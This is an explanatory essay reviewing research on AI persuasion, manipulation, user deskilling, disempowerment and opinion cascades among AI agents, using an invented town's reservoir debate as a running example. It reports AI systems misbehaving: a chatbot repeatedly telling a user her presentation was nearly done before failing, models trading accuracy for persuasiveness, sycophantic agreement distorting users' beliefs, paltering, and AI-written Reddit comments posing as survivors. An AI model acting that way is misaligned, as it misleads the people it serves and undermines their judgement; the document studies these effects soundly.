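Most of these effects faded. Among participants in the attitude experiments who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

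### More claims, less accuracy

Fitting an AI's arguments to each person's profile, which many people fear, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average in the 2025 experiments. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best of the eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. It was more persuasive than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values, and 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

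The researchers tested this explanation in the comparison with human experts. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Because the restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, this does not prove that making fewer claims eliminated the lead. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

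In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims passed an automated fact-check, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

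The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Participants were also poor at telling when a persuader was inaccurate. In the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

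Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, give to charity or both. In their second experiment, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Of the eight strategies tested, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures. The best strategy for collecting signatures let the model combine all the techniques, including stirring emotion, building from small commitments to larger ones and getting people to anticipate regret. Across conditions, the researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing.

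An agent that gets the resident to sign by making her imagine regretting inaction is more like the sighing mother than a lecturer. This isn't necessarily manipulation, because she might really regret doing nothing. On Noggle's account, it would be manipulation if whoever chose the technique wanted her to feel more regret than the case deserved, which can't be determined from the number of signatures.

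### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

An earlier result suggested that AI persuasion might tend to make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a language model argue with about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

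In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The ordinary version, with safeguards, changed belief by about as much in both directions. Participants also thought the models promoting conspiracies made better arguments and taught them more than the models arguing against them.

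Truth did have some advantages. With the model that lacked safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Telling people afterwards that the model had misled them, and correcting its false claims, brought their belief below where it had started. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a conspiracy but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against one. The increase was small partly because the model failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of those conversations, often because the facts it began to set out led it to argue against the conspiracy instead.

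Debunking a conspiracy theory is harder when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do it in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which covers the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the model lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking open-ended questions. The evidence was mixed on whether the conversations made people less conspiratorial about later events.

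### Not knowing who is talking

The reservoir group's agent might also pass for a neighbour. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in three-member groups that worked together by text on puzzles, ethical dilemmas and creative writing. Afterwards, 786 participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human ones as AI, which is hardly better than chance.

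The conversations contained enough clues, such as word choice and tone, for a statistical model to pick out the AI in 95% of the groups with two humans and one AI, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. People relied instead on signs such as quick or scripted replies, which were of little help. They might improve with practice. The researchers also had not warned participants that AI might be present, though residents on the town's forum would get no warning either.

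Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not weaken its influence. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees. It was equally persuasive whether it said it was human or AI. This casts some doubt on the claim that people can correct for an influence once they are aware of it, though participants were told only what they were talking to, not how it chose its arguments.

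Concealment can be wrong even when it doesn't make an argument more persuasive. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a large Reddit forum, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had experimented on its users for months without asking them. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers had posted more than a thousand comments written by language models, using accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

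The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, that the question was important to society, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment. After the outcry, they decided not to publish. Their best defence is that everyone who posts on the forum has asked strangers to change their mind, but users did so under rules that prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Participants in the laboratory experiments on human experts did not know whether they were talking to a machine either, but they had at least agreed to take part in a study.

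The invented life stories can count as manipulation under all three accounts of it, because readers treat a survivor's experience as evidence and no one had lived these experiences. A sound argument posted without a life story is harder to call manipulative, but its readers had still not agreed to be research subjects. Consent is therefore a separate question, and it does not excuse manipulation. A resident who once ticked a box accepting "personalised communications" has not agreed to let a company exploit her fears.

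### Many relevant claims, some of them false

Now suppose the reservoir group's agent says openly that it is an AI arguing for the reservoir, uses no flattery or emotional pressure, and says only what is relevant. But in one conversation it makes 22 factual claims, about 15 accurate and 7 inaccurate, which is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for a maximally persuasive AI. In their average condition, models made between five and six claims, about one of them inaccurate. The resident therefore hears about three times as many true claims as she would from the average model, and about seven times as many false ones.

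If manipulation means bypassing reason, then whether persuading someone with a large number of claims is manipulation depends on why it works. Each claim might add a little weight, or more claims might improve the odds that a listener hears the one that matters to her. In both cases she is using her judgement, though partly on bad information. But she might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without judging the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these possibilities with their data. They note that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, and that AI's effects kept at least as large a share of their strength as those of human persuaders. This is slight evidence against the explanation that people are persuaded by the number of claims alone.

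On the hidden-influence account, the resident can see the arguments but cannot see which ones are false. She also has a weakness that everyone shares, the inability to check 22 claims in ten minutes. If the group chose to present so many claims because people cannot check them, it exploited that weakness and manipulated her. If it merely asked for plenty of facts, whether the group manipulated her is much less clear.

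Noggle's account again would not count this as manipulation, because the group does not intend to give her faulty beliefs. It sincerely believes in the reservoir and would be happy for all 22 claims to be true. This seems too lenient, since the group has read the research and knows roughly how many of the claims will be false.

Klenk's idea of carelessness gives a better answer. Influence is manipulation when the truth of a claim makes no difference to whether the agent makes it. If a group tests ten versions of the agent and keeps the one that changes the most minds, it is manipulating people, even if nobody there ever chose a falsehood. It would be persuading them if it checked the agent's claims and removed the false ones, even when this made the agent less persuasive. This test also avoids the question of whether the software has intentions, because we can judge what the group cared about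 from its choices.

However, checking each claim is not enough. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracies when told to use only accurate arguments. Belief rose by 5 points in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could mislead by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context, known as paltering. The reservoir agent might truthfully give the full cost of repairing the pipes without mentioning that a government grant would pay for half.

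Some of this is normal in open advocacy. Nobody expects a barrister to make the other side's case, and a resident who knows that the group wants the reservoir can look for its opponents. A personal agent has less excuse because it claims to read and select on her behalf, which gives her no reason to look for another side. Leaving out the grant would therefore be a much more serious fault in her Friday summary than in the campaign's chat window.

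### When people can close the window

The laboratory results don't account for how hard it is to reach people. Chen and colleagues point out that a voter has to receive a political message before she can accept or reject it, and most experiments guarantee that she does. In the comparison with human experts, researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation on a policy issue lasted 14 minutes. If one in fifty of the residents the group approached spent that long with the reservoir agent, a 12.9-point shift among them would average out to about a quarter of a point across everyone approached.

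Chen and colleagues also found that chatbots were no more persuasive than the alternatives campaigns already have. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher, both immediately and five weeks later. In their second, with 5,267 people, a chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily. Their chatbots used models from 2024 and early 2025 and relied mainly on listening and rapport, so newer models that supply more information might do better.

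The Reddit experiment took place in ordinary life, where users could ignore the comments. According to a draft of its results, the AI comments earned deltas several times as often as human ones. But the results never went through peer review, and people who post on r/changemyview have already said they are open to changing their minds. A delta also records only that someone said their view had changed that day, and the follow-up to the expert comparison shows how much of such a change can fade within a year.

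Most of the experiments also tested one persuader at a time, whereas a resident during a real campaign hears from both sides and from her friends. Competing messages might cancel each other out. The effects might also add up with repetition, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether further conversations would sustain or strengthen them. The uncertainty about repetition matters most for personal agents, because the resident already reads her own agent's summary every Friday, while a campaign has to win her attention each time. A small slant in the summary would reach her about fifty times a year.

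## Does relying on agents weaken or strengthen a person's own judgement?

Even if nobody slants the Friday summary, reading it for years could change how well the resident judges things for herself. She might lose the habit of weighing evidence, but she might also understand the water decision better than she would have without the summary, because she had no time to read forty council documents.

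Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, sees a danger both in refusing to use an agent and in relying on one. A resident who refuses while developers, campaigners and other residents use theirs may be unable to keep up with decisions that affect her, and so lose effective agency. But if she accepts an agent that frames her choices, the priorities behind them will come less and less from her, and she loses autonomy, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". He thinks AI is already too useful and widespread to reject, so he asks what kind of agent would avoid both dangers.

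### Nudging at scale

One answer is to build agents that gently steer people towards whatever is good for them. Governments and employers already do this with nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. For example, an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein argues in *The Ethics of Influence* that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because every choice is framed in some way. Koralus replies that a frame nobody designed differs from one built for a purpose, much as the streets of an old city that grew gradually differ from those of a planned one.

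Koralus's main argument is about how societies learn. Buyers, sellers and researchers act on what they know, see what happens and adjust. Their separate adjustments produce prices and scientific knowledge without central direction, a process he calls decentralised adaptive learning. He values this process more than its current results, because circumstances change and today's right answer may be wrong in ten years. A nudge relies on its designer's model of how the world works. People who accept the default don't compare the alternatives, so they learn little about them and are slower to notice when the model goes out of date.

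Default pension plans, for example, usually put savings in index funds, which track a whole market at low cost. That may be sensible now, but an employee who has never had to think about investing will be badly placed to react if it stops being sensible. The flow of so much money into the same funds could help make it unwise.

People learn from experience, and partly discover what they value, by making decisions. A nudge in an occasional pension form does little harm to this process, but AI agents could frame almost every decision a person makes. One company's model could then filter much of what a society might otherwise learn from experience. Tailoring the nudges to each person would make abuses harder to spot, for example when an agent writes a summary that only its user sees. An agent that shaped enough of a person's decisions could also shape the standards by which that person would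 judge the agent.

This argument depends more on central control than on nudging itself. If the town's households used ten agents that gave different advice, the town might try more ideas than it would without them. Defaults also free people's attention for the choices they care about, and Koralus accepts that nobody can deliberate about everything. He gives good reasons to expect a loss of learning but offers no measurements.

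### An agent that asks questions

Koralus proposes that agents should question people the way Socrates or a good philosophy tutor would. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is a true belief held for good reasons. A tutor asks about a man who looks at a stopped watch at noon, when it happens to show twelve. The man has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people decide that he doesn't know the time, and then change their view of knowledge. Koralus argues that this change is their own, whether the question came from a tutor, a machine or their own thoughts, because they used their own judgement to answer it.

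He describes the goal as "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in this state if the person would still hold it after considering any question from an appropriate range. She needn't consider them all, which would paralyse her, but she must respond to the ones that come up. The resident's belief that the town's pipes lose a third of their water fails this test. If her agent asked where and when the engineer took the measurement, she would check, find that it covered only one old district in one dry month, and drop the belief.

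The appropriate range of questions comes from communities of people trying to find the truth, such as hydrologists, who tend to agree on what a competent answer must address even when they disagree about the answer. Koralus wants each user to choose which communities her agent draws on. He also wants users to own and control their agents, keep their deliberations private, and choose among competing agents and sets of questions.

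An agent can still steer a person's conclusions by choosing which questions to ask. It could ask a resident five fair questions about the cost of a proposed reservoir and none about what a three-year drought would do to the town. She would do all the reasoning herself and end up opposing the reservoir. She would probably also defend that conclusion more confidently than one she had read in a summary, because it would feel like her own work.

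Koralus acknowledges part of this problem. He concedes that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and that a tutor's own opinions influence which questions the student is asked. He answers that the questioner must be seeking the truth too. But the resident can't easily check whether her agent is doing so, so she again faces the difficulty a layperson has in choosing an expert.

Letting her choose the communities does not solve the problem either. If she joins a group that believes the council is faking the water shortage, her agent will ask that group's questions, and her belief may survive all of them. If the company overrides the group's list, it regains the central control that Koralus set out to avoid. Koralus can reply that she can at least see the questions, and can add her own or borrow a rival agent's list. That is an advantage over a hidden default, but only if she takes the trouble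 to review the questions or change them.

A user may not want an agent that challenges her. Koralus asks who would buy an agent that confronts its owner with health warnings she dislikes. People may also not want an agent that answers a question with another question at the end of a working day.

### Taking the answer

People with a chatbot at hand often accept its answer, even on puzzles they could solve alone. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum, and keeps control of the reasoning.

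The experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

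Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was correct and 80% of the time if it was wrong. The third experiment, with 450 people, added a condition in which participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved, including those where they could have used the chatbot but didn't open it.

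| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Reward and feedback made people more careful. People who received both rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% for people who received neither. But they still did much worse with a faulty chatbot than with no chatbot.

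The word "surrender" may overstate what happened. Shaw and Nave apply it to everyone who followed a wrong answer, which happened in 73% of the cases where someone consulted a faulty chatbot. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone in the first experiment got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it, perhaps after thinking about the puzzle.

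The same figures contain some of the clearest evidence of gain. In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised the share of puzzles solved by 25 percentage points. If people used the chatbot the same way regardless of its reliability, it would have raised the average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. For the group with reward and feedback, who were better at the puzzles to begin with, the threshold would be about 53%. A chatbot that nobody has sabotaged should easily pass both thresholds on puzzles like these. But the water decision has no answer key, so the resident gets none of the feedback that helped people catch errors.

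### After the help is gone

People can get more answers right with an agent and still become worse at working without one. To test this, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

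In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But this comparison was unfair, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI let weak participants pass that test. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand and analysed results from 585 people. The gap in problems solved was smaller, at 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

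How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost exactly the same share as the control group. All these groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but people in the AI group chose how to use it, so the keener ones may have preferred hints.

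Other studies also suggest that relying on AI can weaken people's skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help raised practice scores but lowered later scores without it, while a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. It also describes a trial in which programmers with access to AI learned an unfamiliar software library less well. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

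These experiments mostly show people failing to acquire a skill during a short task. Deskilling in the full sense means losing a skill one already had, and the best-known evidence of that comes from medicine. After several hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics have pointed out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures did not fall significantly. The study raises a reasonable worry, but it can't establish that the AI caused the decline.

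The experiments on learning may matter more for the resident, because she had no expertise in water to lose. She would have learned to read council papers by reading a few, but with her agent she no longer needs to. The longer she goes without practice, the harder she will find it to give up the agent and manage on her own.

Koralus's questioning agent makes the user do the work, but assistants of this kind have had modest results so far. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants that ask questions or hold back answers have prevented losses in later performance, but have not yet left people better off than if they had used no AI. The same paper reports that people handed less of their thinking to a language model when they received feedback meant to make them reflect on how they were using it.

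### Disempowerment in real conversations

People usually want advice on matters very different from puzzles and fractions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In one of their examples, which could come from the invented town, someone who cares about a forest but has no time asks an AI to draft her comment on a development plan, and the comment fails to express her view.

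A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000.

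The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did roughly 5% of those on society and culture or on health. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of use, was below 1%. When beliefs were at risk, the chatbot had usually agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. When actions were at risk, the chatbot had typically written a complete script, often a message to a partner or relative, which the user seemed to send unchanged.

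The transcripts occasionally showed actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users adopted a false belief and showed signs of acting on it. In 0.018%, they took an action and then seemed to recognise that it didn't fit their values. Some who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later told it things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

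In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had visibly judged or acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Companies use ratings of this kind in training, so they could reward models for behaviour that risks disempowering users. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

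Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the study covers only Anthropic's product. It also covers only single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement weakened over time. It is better evidence of how often people hand over personal decisions and how little can be inferred from their satisfaction.

### Feeling capable and being in control

Many people who use AI every day say it has made them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on video diaries from 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and on two-hour interviews in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. They said AI helped them finish tasks, organise their thoughts, understand their feelings, deal with other people and, less often, find their way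 through institutions.

This feeling mattered more to them than accuracy. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation, and after repeated messages that the work was nearly done, it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who received an invented figure in investment advice was just as forgiving, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

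Some of these gains sound like better judgement. A parent in Singapore who knew nothing about support for autistic children used AI to learn which questions to ask, and could then assess whether the clinicians were any good. Hardwig thought laypeople could seldom do something close to this. Other cases are less encouraging. One woman kept revising her emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its writing was better than her own. Another participant caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

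Beacock and colleagues, whose research Google funded, warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. They recruited people who already used AI daily, which leaves out anyone who tried it, felt no benefit and stopped. The interviews are good evidence of why people keep using AI, but they cannot establish how much control these people have gained.

The puzzle experiments measured both confidence and accuracy, and confidence did not closely track accuracy. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, but raised the share of puzzles they solved only from 46% to about 51%, averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Confidence did not fall noticeably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

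The resident may feel better informed without her judgement having improved. Better tests are whether she can spot a mistake in her summary, whether she could follow a council debate without the agent, and whether the letters it sends say what she thinks after reflection. There is some evidence that AI can leave a lasting gain, since the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories still had an effect two months later, when no chatbot was present. But that shows a lasting change in a belief, not necessarily a greater ability to judge the next one.

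### What the resident can safely hand over

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can't navigate by the stars anymore but has satellite navigation. They count losing a skill as disempowering only when a person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her, or to act on her values. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly see the danger in "unstructured delegation", in which people let AI take over evaluation without adopting new practices that keep them involved, such as requiring the AI to justify its claims and use varied sources.

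Older tools mostly left evaluation to the user. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that retained knowledge declined with generative AI. According to the paper, calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made mathematical work faster without this decline. It suggests that the earlier tools took over narrow tasks, while a student can give generative AI the reasoning.

The resident can therefore let her agent find the date of the consultation, convert litres into bathtubs, translate a technical term or format her letter. If it gets one of these wrong, she can usually tell, and she doesn't need the practice to form a view about the reservoir. She has more to lose if she lets it decide which of two conflicting figures to believe, or how to weigh a higher water bill against a dry garden, because making those decisions herself is how she would learn to notice a bad summary.

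Summarising falls in between, because it saves her hours but choosing what to leave out takes judgement. She could get some practice by reading one original document a month and comparing it with the summary, though none of these studies measures how much is enough.

Suppose she asks her agent whether the town should build the reservoir. One agent tells her it shouldn't, because the pipes lose a third of their water and repairs would be cheaper. She has saved an evening if that is right, but if it is wrong, she has nothing in front of her to help her find out. The puzzle experiments suggest she will probably accept the wrong answer and feel more confident than before.

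Another agent tells her that the engineer measured the loss in one district during one dry month, and links to the report. It explains that supporters of the reservoir expect longer droughts, while opponents expect repairs to save enough water, and it gives each side's evidence. It then points out that the two sides also disagree about who should pay and how much risk of shortages the town should accept, and asks for her view. She can still reach the wrong conclusion, but she knows what it depends on and which new facts should change her mind.

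Setting out a dispute also has drawbacks. An agent that presents every question as open would mislead her about what the engineer measured, which the report settles. A plain answer and a link would serve her better on points like that. The agent also chooses which disagreements to mention, so it can slant an account of a dispute as easily as a list of questions. Its account might take her fifteen minutes to read, while the verdict takes one. If she rates her agent after each summary, as chatbot users often do, she may well rate the verdict higher.

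## What changes when agents learn from one another?

Even an agent that sets out both sides of the water dispute may be relying largely on what other agents wrote. If thirty agents read one another's posts before writing their own, and one of them misreads the engineer's report, its mistake about the pipes can reach thirty households instead of one. A resident who checks her summary against a neighbour's won't catch the mistake, because both summaries will contain it.

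### Following earlier posts

A belief cascade begins when copying others makes more sense than relying on one's own information. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani and colleagues described such cascades among people in 1992, and they could also happen among agents on the town's forum. In an invented example, agents post one at a time on whether repairs alone would save enough water. Each has read one document, which has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer, and can see the earlier verdicts but not the documents behind them.

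The first agent posts whatever its document suggests. If the second agent's document agrees, the third agent sees two matching verdicts. It goes along with them even if its own document points the other way, because it has two pieces of evidence against one. Its post then reveals nothing about its document, so the fourth agent and every later one are in the same position as the third. If agents follow their own documents whenever the evidence is tied, the forum will settle on the wrong answer one time in five, however many agents join. A vote among 101 agents that had not seen one another's posts would almost never be wrong.

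Language models sometimes follow a crowd. Lee and colleagues cite research in which agents changed their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Salesforce, tests in more detail how opinions spread among agents. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations with networks of 18 to 42 agents, linked in the same pattern as real Twitter users. In each run, one or two agents argued about a policy statement, while the others read a feed and could post, like or repost. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured every listener's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

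When two persuaders argued on opposite sides, listeners moved towards the persuaders whose posts they saw. Each post was associated with a tiny change, but a listener saw about 50 from each side, and together these accounted for shifts of 0.16 to 0.32. Arguments also spread through agents that had not been told to persuade anyone. Relayed posts against the statement accounted for a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053, depending on the model, while those in favour had a detectable effect in only two of the four models.

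The title overstates these results. Relaying mattered, but usually much less than hearing from the persuader directly. With a single persuader, most agents in the four sparser networks moved towards its view, yet the number of its posts they had seen, directly or through others, predicted almost none of the movement. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, so they describe the links as associations. They used models from 2024 and 2025 and did not compare the results with human behaviour.

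Only 0.18% of the listeners' messages announced a change of side, though their measured opinions shifted much more often than that. An agent could stop supporting the repairs without posting anything that showed it, so someone following the town's debate by reading the forum could miss the change.

### Agents built alike

Agents can also agree without copying one another. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, often with similar methods, so the models may share leanings. If the arguments on a question are roughly balanced, a shared leaning can decide which answer each agent gives. Agents that work for rival campaigns, or for households with nothing in common, may then reach the same answer separately.

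The cascade study contains some evidence of this. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, the agents' opinions ended close to the opinions the same model gave when asked without any conversation. The order of topics was also similar across all four models, which came from OpenAI and Google, with final opinions higher on climate and economic policy than on cultural and social norms. Similar training is a plausible explanation, but the study did not test it.

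Interaction can also produce a bias that no agent shows when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of one model play a naming game in groups of 24. In each round, the researchers paired agents at random and asked each to choose one of the same ten letters. Agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. They remembered their last five games but did not know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

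The letters should have been equally likely to win, but some won far more often than others. To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M. Agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, showing no detectable preference, but about 56% of the time by their third. This shift came from how they responded to failed matches. Agents that failed to match with M and then Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that failed with Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. As M became more common, choosing it led to more matches, which made agents even more likely to choose it.

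A safety tester who questioned each agent separately at the start would have found nothing wrong. In the town, a personal agent could likewise pass every test of balance and still contribute to a slanted forum. But choosing a letter is a very simple case, because no evidence can show that M is wrong. Different models also favoured different letters, so a group that mixed models might be less likely to settle on any one model's favourite, though the experiment did not test this.

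### Many accounts, few sources

People often treat agreement as evidence, which is reasonable when the sources are independent. If forty residents report the same water pressure, their agreement is much stronger evidence if each of them measured it than if thirty-nine copied the fortieth. Agents can conceal such copying because they rewrite what they read. Two summaries of one faulty article may share no sentence, so an agent that finds both may count them as separate reports.

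Suppose n agents are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average estimate is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) agents with independent errors. For 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two agents.

A single operator can also control many accounts. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested something close to this. They took groups of agents that had already agreed on one of two letters and added agents that always chose the other. The share of added agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%. Similar experiments with people have pointed to a threshold of about 25%.

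Barrie and Törnberg challenge the whole experiment, arguing that the models may recognise a familiar game from their training data and reproduce the expected ending, and that agents which repeat a successful choice will agree almost automatically. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that if every pair stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. They add that a model reciting the standard solution would keep the established letter rather than give way to a minority. This answers the charge of recitation well, but choosing letters is still not much like judging evidence.

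Outside the laboratory, the clearest example of manufactured agreement comes from Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in the main sample, nearly all on one day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The accounts concentrated on new posts with few votes, where their comments would be among the first.

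The four accounts' comments varied more in wording than those of ordinary accounts, so a reader comparing them would have had little reason to connect the accounts. Li attributes them to one operator because of the timing, but acknowledges that the varied wording could also mean there were several. The case shows how easily someone can create the appearance of a crowd. Li did not measure whether the comments changed any agent's view.

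### How much of Moltbook was the agents' own?

Moltbook became famous because its agents appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and written manifestos against humanity. Li examined these and other sensations by looking at when accounts posted. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. Irregular posting suggests a person is prompting the agent.

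Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough for Li to class as autonomous, and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence. The rest fell in between. None of the six sensations Li traced had clearly begun with an autonomous account.

Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human influence, since a faulty server can also cause it. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But the paper reports in one place that the human-influenced accounts came back first, and in another that the scheduled agents did. The percentages are therefore best read as rough estimates.

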